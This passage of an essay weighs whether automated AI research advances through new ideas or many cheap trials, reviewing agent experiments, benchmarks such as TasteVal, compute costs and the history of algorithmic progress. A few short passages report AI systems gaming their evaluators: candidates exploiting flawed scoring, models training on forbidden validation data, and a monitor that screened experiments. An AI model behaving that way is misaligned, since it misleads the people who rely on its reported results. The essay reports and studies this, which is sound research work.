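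One bug caused the program to evaluate models on contaminated data. Two others made it ignore the agents' choices of loss function and pooling method, so the agents were comparing options that had no effect. The agents ran thousands of experiments without questioning whether the program was following their instructions. As people repaired the bugs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245.

Li reports one change to the search space. The agents proposed joining the outputs of three backbones, which the original list did not allow, and tried more than 50 versions. This is better evidence of architecture research than the 94%, although the best version ranked tenth overall and combining several models is a standard technique.

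### Fifteen attempts or fifteen fresh starts

Karpathy's argument for autoresearch relies on the agent learning from one experiment to the next. The most direct test of this comes from another field. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent to write programs for DNA motif discovery, the task of finding the short DNA patterns where a particular protein attaches.

Smith designed the agent to follow the scientific method. Before each change, it wrote a hypothesis and a numerical prediction. After the test, it compared the result with the prediction and updated its notes. When progress stopped, a second agent, named after the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, suggested a new way of looking at the problem, inspired by an unrelated subject such as architecture.

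It produced a program that distinguishes real binding sequences from shuffled ones. Across 132 proteins, the program scored 0.842 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803 and took 11 times as long.

Smith then ran a preregistered experiment to test which parts of the method had helped. It compared ten versions of the loop, most with some component removed or changed. Each version was run ten times with the same language model, GLM-4.7, and each run tested about fifteen programs. As a control, Smith collected about 200 independent attempts, in each of which a fresh agent wrote one program without seeing earlier results. Smith used these to test whether a loop could beat the best of fifteen independent attempts.

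Seven of the ten versions could not beat the best of fifteen independent attempts, which had an expected score of 0.846 on the small proxy benchmark. A loop with none of the scientific scaffolding also averaged 0.846, while the full scientific method averaged 0.794 and used seven to eight times as many tokens as the independent attempts. The simplest loop was the clear winner, at 0.890. It gave the agent little more than the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and its last attempt.

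The count of seven depends somewhat on the control, which was independent attempts that used the plain prompt. When the control attempts used the scaffold's prompt instead, only the simplest loop clearly beat them, and one other version was borderline.

The agent's predictions are a more direct measure of insight. Depending on the version, between 32% and 61% of the scores fell inside the range the agent had predicted, and most of the rest fell below it. The predictions did not become more accurate during a run. The agent could fill in all the steps of the scientific method without gaining a better understanding of which changes would work.

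Even the simplest loop's advantage disappeared on a separate benchmark of 53 proteins. Its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the best program from any loop and 0.876 for the best independent attempt. In one run, the loop increasingly fitted quirks of the proxy, so a late program had a higher proxy score than earlier ones but scored only 0.699 on the benchmark, down from 0.844.

The evidence doesn't fully support Smith's conclusion that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what the model learned in training. Smith studied one problem with one model and small budgets, and used the separate benchmark to pick the best of each group for the final comparison, which a real search could not do. The simplest loop did learn something about its proxy, and its advantage might have survived if the proxy had matched the real goal more closely. Still, the result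 agrees with Gideoni and colleagues' finding that plain sampling often did as well as a more elaborate search in program evolution.

The evaluator also seems to have mattered early in the project. In the first phase, the agent tested 236 programs on artificial data and then went 49 runs without an accepted improvement. Smith discovered that the artificial benchmark was a poor guide to real performance, and that the software was deleting the detailed results before the agent could read them. After Smith replaced the benchmark with real data and repaired the feedback, the agent made two large advances in its first 11 experiments, so more runs on the old benchmark would probably have been wasted.

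### Whether better models change the result

Models have improved since most of these experiments, and the runs by Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a stronger model helps most when the search space is wide. Their agent that edits code ended at 0.9910 with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, no better than the default, but reached 0.9814 with a 27-billion-parameter model and 0.9770 with Opus 4.6. For agents restricted to the fourteen settings, moving from the smallest model to the 27-billion-parameter one made almost no difference. A current model might well beat TPE.

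Beating TPE would not show what kind of gain the agent had found. A better test is to tune the recipe first and then measure what the agent adds. OPAL's run on Amharic text was a small version of this test, and tuning accounted for most of the gain. But that was a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence of what a newer model could do with 700 experiments.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Chenglei Si and colleagues built a system that turns research ideas from language models into code and tests many of them in parallel. Using evolutionary search, the system cut the training time of a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 within ten rounds. On a second task, improving a model's mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%.

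These are large gains over the starting recipes, and some of the ideas were real algorithmic changes. But people in the NanoGPT speedrun had already cut training time to about two minutes. The models' ideas also tended to stop improving early in the search.

Si and colleagues then used the test results to train the model that proposed the ideas. The model's average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because it learned to repeat a few simple changes that reliably worked. Raising the mean while reducing the spread is a poor fit for a search that keeps only its best candidate.

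Directing the agent to new material may do more to widen its ideas. Karpathy's second round produced new mechanisms after he added one sentence to the instructions, without changing the loop. He said he was working on a system to queue ideas from papers and code repositories. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion reported that giving Claude a tool for searching papers had noticeably increased the variety of methods it suggested. An agent with such a tool could have found modded-nanogpt on its own, but the smear gate was in there because people had already tested it.

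## What experiments cost and when more of them stop helping

Karpathy's agent could try 700 changes in two days because each test took only a few minutes. In other searches, a test took anything from a fraction of a millisecond to more than a day of GPU time. The table lists the tests from shortest to longest.

| Search | Candidates tested | Cost of each test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | 9 to 43 trillion | Under a millisecond on one core | 1.8 points better than a two-layer network, using known techniques |
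| ShinkaEvolve, nine mathematical problems | 500 to 800 per problem | About a minute and 3 cents | Beat the best result from before AlphaEvolve on four of nine |
| Program evolution, GPU load balancing | 100 | Under 30 cents | 13 times as fast as a private method of equal quality |
| Autoresearch on nanochat | About 700 | About 4 minutes | Training time cut by 11% |
| Lion | 20,000 to 30,000 per search | Up to 20 minutes on one chip | About 0.6 points over AdamW on ImageNet, little or nothing on large language models |
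| Primer | About 25,000 | 1.1 chip-hours | Half the compute of the best hand-made baseline |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 2.4 GPU-hours | 1.2 points over the best published hand-designed network |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 3.8 GPU-hours | 0.1 points over NASNet at the same size |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 11 GPU-hours | Small gains over hand-designed linear attention |
| Zoph and Le's controller | 12,800 | 21 to 42 GPU-hours | Roughly matched hand-designed networks |

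Search has achieved the most per unit of compute where each test takes seconds or minutes. Primer is the main exception, with a large gain from tests that averaged over an hour. AutoML-Zero had by far the fastest tests and found almost nothing new, so speed is not enough. Quick tests also tend to be accurate, so it is hard to tell how much each advantage helps. For example, checking a circle packing takes moments and gives a definite answer, while training a small network for hours gives only an indication of how a large one will perform.

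### The bill

The best-known estimate of a search's carbon emissions was too high by a factor of almost ninety. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell and two colleagues estimated that the search behind the Evolved Transformer had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes. David Patterson and colleagues, including the three people who had run the search, put the figure at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but it had used a small proxy task. That difference explains a factor of about 19, and Google's efficient chips and data centres explain most of the rest.

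*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) used measured data to total the computing behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training and development took 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82.2% went to development (tuning, comparisons of data mixtures, failed runs and other experiments). Experiments made up 68.5% of the computing for pretraining, the first stage of training, and 97.5% for the stage where the team refined the mixture of training data. Including the computing used to generate artificial training data, the project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of energy and emitted about 4,251 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 15 times the mistaken estimate for the Evolved Transformer.

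Companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The remainder includes synthetic data generation and unreleased models as well as experiments.

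Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years. In the bell-curve model, such an increase in trials, from 10,000 to a million, improves the best result by one standard deviation, and only if each trial still uses the same amount of computing and its score can be trusted.

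### Noise

Training the same design twice gives two different scores. Suppose the candidates' true quality has variance s² and the measurement noise has variance t². The scores then have variance s² + t², so the best of n scores is on average √(s² + t²) × Eₙ above the mean, where Eₙ is the expected best of n draws from a standard bell curve. Only a fraction s²/(s² + t²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true quality:

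s² / √(s² + t²) × Eₙ

Suppose the candidates' true quality and the noise in each score both have variance 1, and a laboratory can do 10,000 runs. If it tests 10,000 candidates once each, the winner scores about 5.5 on average, but its true quality averages 2.7. If it tests 2,500 candidates four times each, averaging the scores cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the winner's true quality to 3.1. With 625 candidates tested sixteen times each, the winner's true quality falls to 3.0, so the laboratory can also repeat too much.

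Reaching 3.1 with single runs would take about 117,000 candidates. In this example, knowing how noisy the test is and planning for it improves the result as much as a nearly twelvefold increase in computing would.

A laboratory can do better still by retesting only the promising candidates. Gideoni and colleagues, who ran into this problem when evolving agent scaffolds, estimate that retesting the top fifth costs about half as much as giving every candidate the longer test.

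Experienced researchers seem to handle noise better than current models. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared 20 language models with 24 human experts on eight unpublished machine learning problems, such as choosing training data. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU. The model or person only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them, so differences in programming skill mattered little. In the strongest human attempts among the transcripts they reviewed, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

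### Selecting on the same validation set

Repeating a run averages out luck in training but not in the choice of validation examples, because every repeat uses the same ones. If a network is right 97% of the time, its measured accuracy on 5,000 images has a standard error of 0.24 points. If the networks' errors were independent, the best of 20,000 equally good networks would score about one point above its true accuracy. The real effect is smaller because networks tend to fail on the same images, but most of the differences between architecture search methods were also less than one point.

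Autoresearch risks overfitting to its validation set, because its agent chooses among hundreds of experiments by their score on that one set. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, Karpathy acknowledged this risk. Overfitting seems to have done little damage on nanochat, where the improved recipe also did better on 22 other tests.

The usual safeguard is a second test set whose scores are hidden from the search. In TasteVal, the model sees only validation scores, and the final result comes from the hidden set. Jaffe and Sherburn also let one model do both the design and the coding. It completed about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score, but did no better overall.

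Some candidates score well by exploiting the evaluator, like the program that balanced the load between GPUs by ignoring most of the experts. Repeating the test doesn't expose them, because they get the same false score every time. Testing more candidates makes the search more likely to include one. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including one, and a search of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Such a candidate often gets the highest score, so the search often selects it.

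In TasteVal, a third of the invalid submissions had trained on the validation set, which the rules forbid. The auditors found no cheating in the final submissions of four of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Jaffe and Sherburn had worded the prompts to discourage it, and a monitor checked each experiment before it ran. Such checks are practical for a few dozen experiments but would be much harder for thousands.

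### Proxies that change their order with scale

A search on small models is useful only if their scores predict which models will be best at full scale. Suppose a candidate's small-model score and its full-scale quality are both normally distributed, with correlation r. The expected full-scale quality of the top scorer among n candidates is then r × Eₙ standard deviations above the mean, where Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With r = 0.9, the best of 100 candidates reaches 2.3. With r = 0.5, the best of 10,000 reaches only 1.9, and matching the first search would take about 180,000 trials.

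Research on choosing training data shows how a proxy can fail and how an insight can fix it. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training text, ranking the resulting datasets first with a 125-million-parameter model and then with a billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. At an ordinary learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. Even on the small model alone, a slight change in the learning rate could reverse the order of two datasets.

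A single training step shows why. With learning rate η, it changes the validation loss by roughly

−ηa + ½η²b,

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text and b measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose text A has a = 3 and b = 8, and text B has a = 2 and b = 1. At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.26 and B by about 0.20, so A looks better. At η = 0.5, A lowers it by 0.50 and B by about 0.88.

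Wang and colleagues therefore trained the small model with a very low learning rate, where the second term hardly matters. Lowering the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised the correlation between the small and large models' rankings to more than 0.95. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that a low enough rate preserves the order of the datasets' best achievable losses as the network gets wider. More runs at the old rate would have reduced the noise in the small model's ranking but not corrected it.

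The repair may not work for other choices, such as how many times to repeat training text when it is scarce. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), 36 repetitions of text derived from Wikipedia gave a lower loss than 24 in a model with 35 million parameters. In a model little more than twice as large, with 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats, a unit of prediction error. A very low learning rate probably wouldn't help here, because too much repetition makes a model memorize its text, and a barely trained model memorizes little.

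The paper also points out that measuring the small model more precisely does not show how the ranking will change with model size. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that small experiments alone cannot establish that their results hold at scale, so larger ones are needed. Some abilities don't show up in small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on certain benchmarks only models trained with a lot of compute do better than chance, so a small-scale search cannot use those benchmarks to choose between candidates.

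### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Together, 2,016 five-minute training runs add up to a week of training, but they can't replace a week-long run, because each starts from an untrained model and none shows what happens on the sixth day. Adding GPUs shortens a long run only up to a point, because each training step depends on the result of the previous one.

Experiments build on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a laboratory has the compute for 1,000 runs. If it does them all at once, the expected best result is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If it does ten rounds of 100, starting each from the last winner, the expected gain is 2.5 standard deviations per round, or 25 in total. This assumes that every round has the same spread and that the gains add up, which is far too optimistic, but even a fraction of that advantage would matter. However, ten rounds take ten times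 as long as one, no matter how many GPUs the laboratory owns.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider what a million AI researchers could achieve. Even an unlimited number of excellent researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some advances build on earlier ones. Training a new generation of models can take months. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects this delay to slow progress but not necessarily stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms also shorten training runs.

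Extra time helps only if the researcher learns from the earlier results. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models often just tuned the settings of their first working solution.

### Can research labour replace computing?

Economists approach the question from the other side. They ask how much faster a laboratory would progress if it had far more researchers, human or artificial, but no more computers. A common model is

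speed = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p),

where K is computing for research, L is labour, and both equal 1 today. The number p determines how easily one replaces the other. If p is negative, Lᵖ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the speed can never exceed 2^(−1/p). At p = −0.4 the ceiling is 5.7 times today's speed, even with unlimited labour. If p is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

Economists usually report the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1/(1 − p). Values above 1 mean labour can replace computing, and values below 1 mean each needs the other. One estimate for labour and equipment in American manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to p = −0.4.

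In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. It rose a lot, which gave an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing appeared to be good substitutes.

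Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies did not replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

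Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second estimate, and they warn that the second result could be badly wrong because of it. A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, still calls the findings inconclusive.

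Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a fixed stock of computers limits progress less than it seems to. Researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop hopeless ones early, and more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Estimates from manufacturing also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. The paper argues that progress would have slowed over the past decade if it depended on near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing.

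That reply is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence that laboratories could do without growth in computing. Computing grew throughout the decade, so nobody observed what researchers achieve without that growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that estimates of software progress may include gains that only rising computing made possible. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team reports finding that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, so smaller experiments would have been of limited use for those advances.

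Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimate from computing's share of research spending that a 1% increase in computing raises research effort by about two thirds of a percent, and that a 1% increase in labour raises it by about one third of a percent. Increasing labour alone therefore has a third of the effect that earlier calculations assumed.

Recent figures from Anthropic fit this surprisingly well. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) cites a METR evaluation in which the company's rate of progress doubled in the year to October 2026, while staff informally reported a twelvefold rise in productivity. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumption, twelve times the labour would speed up research by the cube root of twelve, or about 2.3. However, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR's public report omits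 most of the evidence that METR found informative.

Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments that give researchers computing budgets at random and compare what they discover. A small test along these lines, reported in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), found no sign that more computing improved an AI agent's research. When OpenAI's Codex repeated eight research tasks on much more powerful GPUs, the average review score of its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by how it designed experiments, although the automatic reviewers also scored agents' papers too highly.

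### How much computing a good choice saves

TasteVal holds computing fixed and varies the researcher. Its main measure is a *compute multiplier*. If the best human attempt needs 20 GPU-hours to reach some score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Better choices of experiments can therefore replace a lot of computing, at least on problems that fit on one GPU.

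The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final solutions, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months. Models have become much faster at matching an expert's result, but their progress beyond that point is slower.

These savings came from known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by searching the literature for each component. Below a multiplier of 0.5, most submissions tuned a known recipe, and above it, most combined several known methods. None contained a component that the classifier judged to be new. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 GPU-hours may be too little for an invention to produce a gain.

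Part of the saving also depends on a ready-made evaluator. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation set and the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0 had to build its own test, often from public data that might resemble the hidden set, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict 1,173 validation scores from the description of each experiment and the earlier results in the same run. They measured the error in units of the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of that gap. By the definition used here, correct predictions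 of untested cases are evidence of insight, so models have some. However, they still have to run most experiments to learn the results.

Whether extra thinking is worth its cost depends on the price of an experiment. The 40 GPU-hours in a TasteVal run cost about $100. An average attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments. It used computing about 1.4 times as efficiently, though the difference could be chance. The extra thinking added roughly $140 to the cost of a run, more than the whole GPU budget.

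Developing Olmo 3 took 6.85 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $17 million at the same hourly rate. Choosing experiments well enough to halve that compute would save more than $8 million, enough to pay for over 900 of the expert attempts.

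## Whether new ideas or more trials drove progress, 2012 to 2026

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of about 22,000, according to a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. Faster chips and larger budgets brought further gains. Search could have produced most of the gain from methods if it came from many small adjustments, but more trials would not have helped much if it came from a few changes that no search space of the time included.

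### Taking a modern language model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct this gain from individual innovations. They measured each innovation by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method needs a fifth of the old one's computation to reach the same loss, its gain is 5.

They began with a small transformer and switched one component at a time between an older and a newer version. The components were the activation function, the way the network encodes word positions, the normalization that keeps signals at a steady size, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer. Most of these changes gave a gain of less than 2, and the learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the one for replacing a recurrent network with a transformer, would give a total of 21.7,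 but all the changes together gave only 7.9. The total stays below 100 even with published estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better training text.

Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, in a range of sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They put the part of the loss that no model can avoid at 1.9. The rest of the loss fell steadily with training compute, C:

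- Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect. Giving a transformer 100 times as much computation lowers its avoidable loss by 35%. An LSTM needs about 600 times as much for the same reduction, so the transformer's advantage in computation grows sixfold. In the experiments, that advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Undoing four improvements researchers had made to the transformer since 2017 lowered its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089.

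The other change that depends on scale is in how researchers divide additional computation between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that ten times the computation should go to a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. The earlier rule was wrong partly because Kaplan's group had fitted it to models that were too small.

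The table shows the gains from these changes at the largest training budgets of 2023. The shares use logarithms because gains multiply. For example, two tenfold gains produce a hundredfold gain, so each has a share of one half.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |
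| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

By the definition used here, both large changes were insights. The transformer changed the space of designs people considered, and the Chinchilla rule predicted the best model size for budgets nobody had yet tried. But the rule also depended on trials, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 training runs. At any one budget, the split between model size and amount of training text is a single number. Ordinary hyperparameter optimization could tune it, but each trial would be a full-scale training run, which the rule let laboratories avoid.

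### How far to trust the attribution

The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train, while the 2023 figures are for 1.3 × 10²², so the two curves have to hold over almost five more orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller than measured, the total gain is 485, and if it is 25% larger, the total gain is 35,860. The two large changes account for most of the gain in either case. Ho's estimate of 22,000 is also 6.5 times the central estimate. Better data, many small innovations, or errors in either estimate could explain the difference.

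I would put more weight on a problem with the baseline.

The transformer in these experiments benefits from years of tuning by thousands of people, while the LSTM follows a recipe from 2017. Gundlach and colleagues left out later recurrent designs such as xLSTM. If nobody had thought of the transformer, much of that effort would have gone into recurrent networks, and some of the gain would have come anyway. The figure of 352 therefore measures the gap between two designs, and probably overstates how much progress would have been lost without the transformer.

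The dependence on scale is also a problem for searches that rely on small tests. The transformer would have passed such a test, because even tiny transformers beat LSTMs. Other changes may help only large models, or even harm small ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers could miss these changes entirely, and a search with a five-minute proxy task would discard them.

### Better text

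Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which covers 2019 to 2025. For each year, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text.

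Better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better model recipes gave 3.7. The smaller gain from recipes is compatible with giving the transformer much of the credit, because the 2019 recipe already included it. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, dataset builders were filtering scrapes of the whole web, sometimes with a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model.

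These gains are the best historical evidence for search. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many of them look like things automated researchers could test by training on different text and measuring the result. Someone first had to think of using a classifier to choose the pages, but after that the work was largely trial and error. The largest improvement on nanochat's leaderboard also came from changing the training text.

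Patel and Han doubt that the result holds for the largest models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs, but a large model has room for almost any text, and strict filtering leaves so little that the model must train on it dozens of times. They also think that compute-equivalent gain understates the value of work on models. Much of that work has kept training from breaking down as models grew, which lets researchers use larger compute budgets but doesn't improve the results they get from small ones.

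### Small steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon had its first success, has a public record of every improvement. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss on eight GPUs. The training took 45 minutes in May 2024 and 39.9 seconds by October 2026.

Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the NanoGPT speedrun records since the start of 2025. The first 29 cut the time from 214 seconds to 132, or by about 40% after adjusting for changes in how the organizers timed the runs. The median record saved 1.2%, and the largest saved 7.6%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks down part of this progress into 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six software engineering changes saved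 about 9.

The table classifies two important steps from 2024, the four largest of those 29 records, and a much larger step from October 2026.

| Step | Speed-up | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.35 times | New optimizer, from theory and trials by hand |
| FlexAttention | 1.4 times | Newly released software library |
| 8-bit output layer and two adjustments | 1.08 times | Known technique and tuning |
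| Tighter limit on the model's output scores | 1.05 times | One number, halved |
| Merged weight matrices, mixed attention windows and other changes | 1.05 times | Engineering and tuning |
| "Backout" connection and tuning | 1.04 times | New connection between layers |
| N-gram hints | 6 times | New source of information for the model |

An agent could try most of these changes today, and a classical search could have found the halved number. In the first year, contestants also took many techniques from published work, including the squared ReLU that the search behind Primer had found. But the list contains only successes, and nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded each record, so we can't use it to estimate how many trials it takes to replace an idea.

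The speedrun's design favours small steps. It started from a transformer, so the largest change of the period was already in the baseline. Its task also stays the same size, so a method that helps only at larger scale gets no credit.

Even so, Brunborg's own record cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with one idea, which was to give the network hints based on n-grams, or runs of a few consecutive tokens. The program retrieves what followed the same n-gram elsewhere, which is a good clue to what comes next. This speed-up is larger than that of all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 30% of the contest's total speed-up since May 2024.

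N-gram language models are decades old, and an earlier record had already added a learned table for pairs of tokens, so this idea recombined known parts. But tuning the existing parts would not have produced it. The idea may matter much less outside the contest. A large model has already learned what usually follows common phrases, so the hints probably help it less, the opposite of the transformer's pattern.

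### Agents in the same contest

Prime Intellect's agents beat the human record on the speedrun's optimizer track in May 2026, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours. In one session, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check so that the agents could not just recombine published methods, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

Poor testing may explain part of this failure. The agents sometimes dropped promising optimizers too early because they had not retuned basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect cites Soap, an optimizer that treats weights as matrices, as an example from the first session. Soap later became part of both agents' best recipes. From outside, rejecting a good idea after a careless test looks the same as having no good ideas.

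Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. In 8.7 days, the best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. GPT-5.5, one of the two models used in May, closed 8.1% in about a day.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday and a rise in the number of experiments, and says people still set the priorities. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

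These figures measure labour. A sweep over learning rates and a new architecture would both count towards the 26% if Claude led the projects. The number of agent-workdays does not show how many went into trials that a simple program could have run.

Progress has also sped up, though the cause is uncertain. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson credits additional labour, mostly from AI, with roughly doubling the speed of progress. But he thinks some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, as when laboratories began using reinforcement learning on a large scale.

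The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a stronger version of this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first acceleration, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with the similar one a year later. Anthropic may just have adopted the same idea after OpenAI did.

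### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that avoid this complication because they describe models before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out text from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity is another name for average prediction loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

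*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. Until February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. The measurements have weaknesses because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which can shift the scores, and has only a small amount of held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts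 this.

If the acceleration is real, automated research could explain it. Agents would run more experiments and find more improvements, which would go into the next base model. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, people had done the research at the usual pace, and OpenAI combined the results with computing power it had not previously managed to use.

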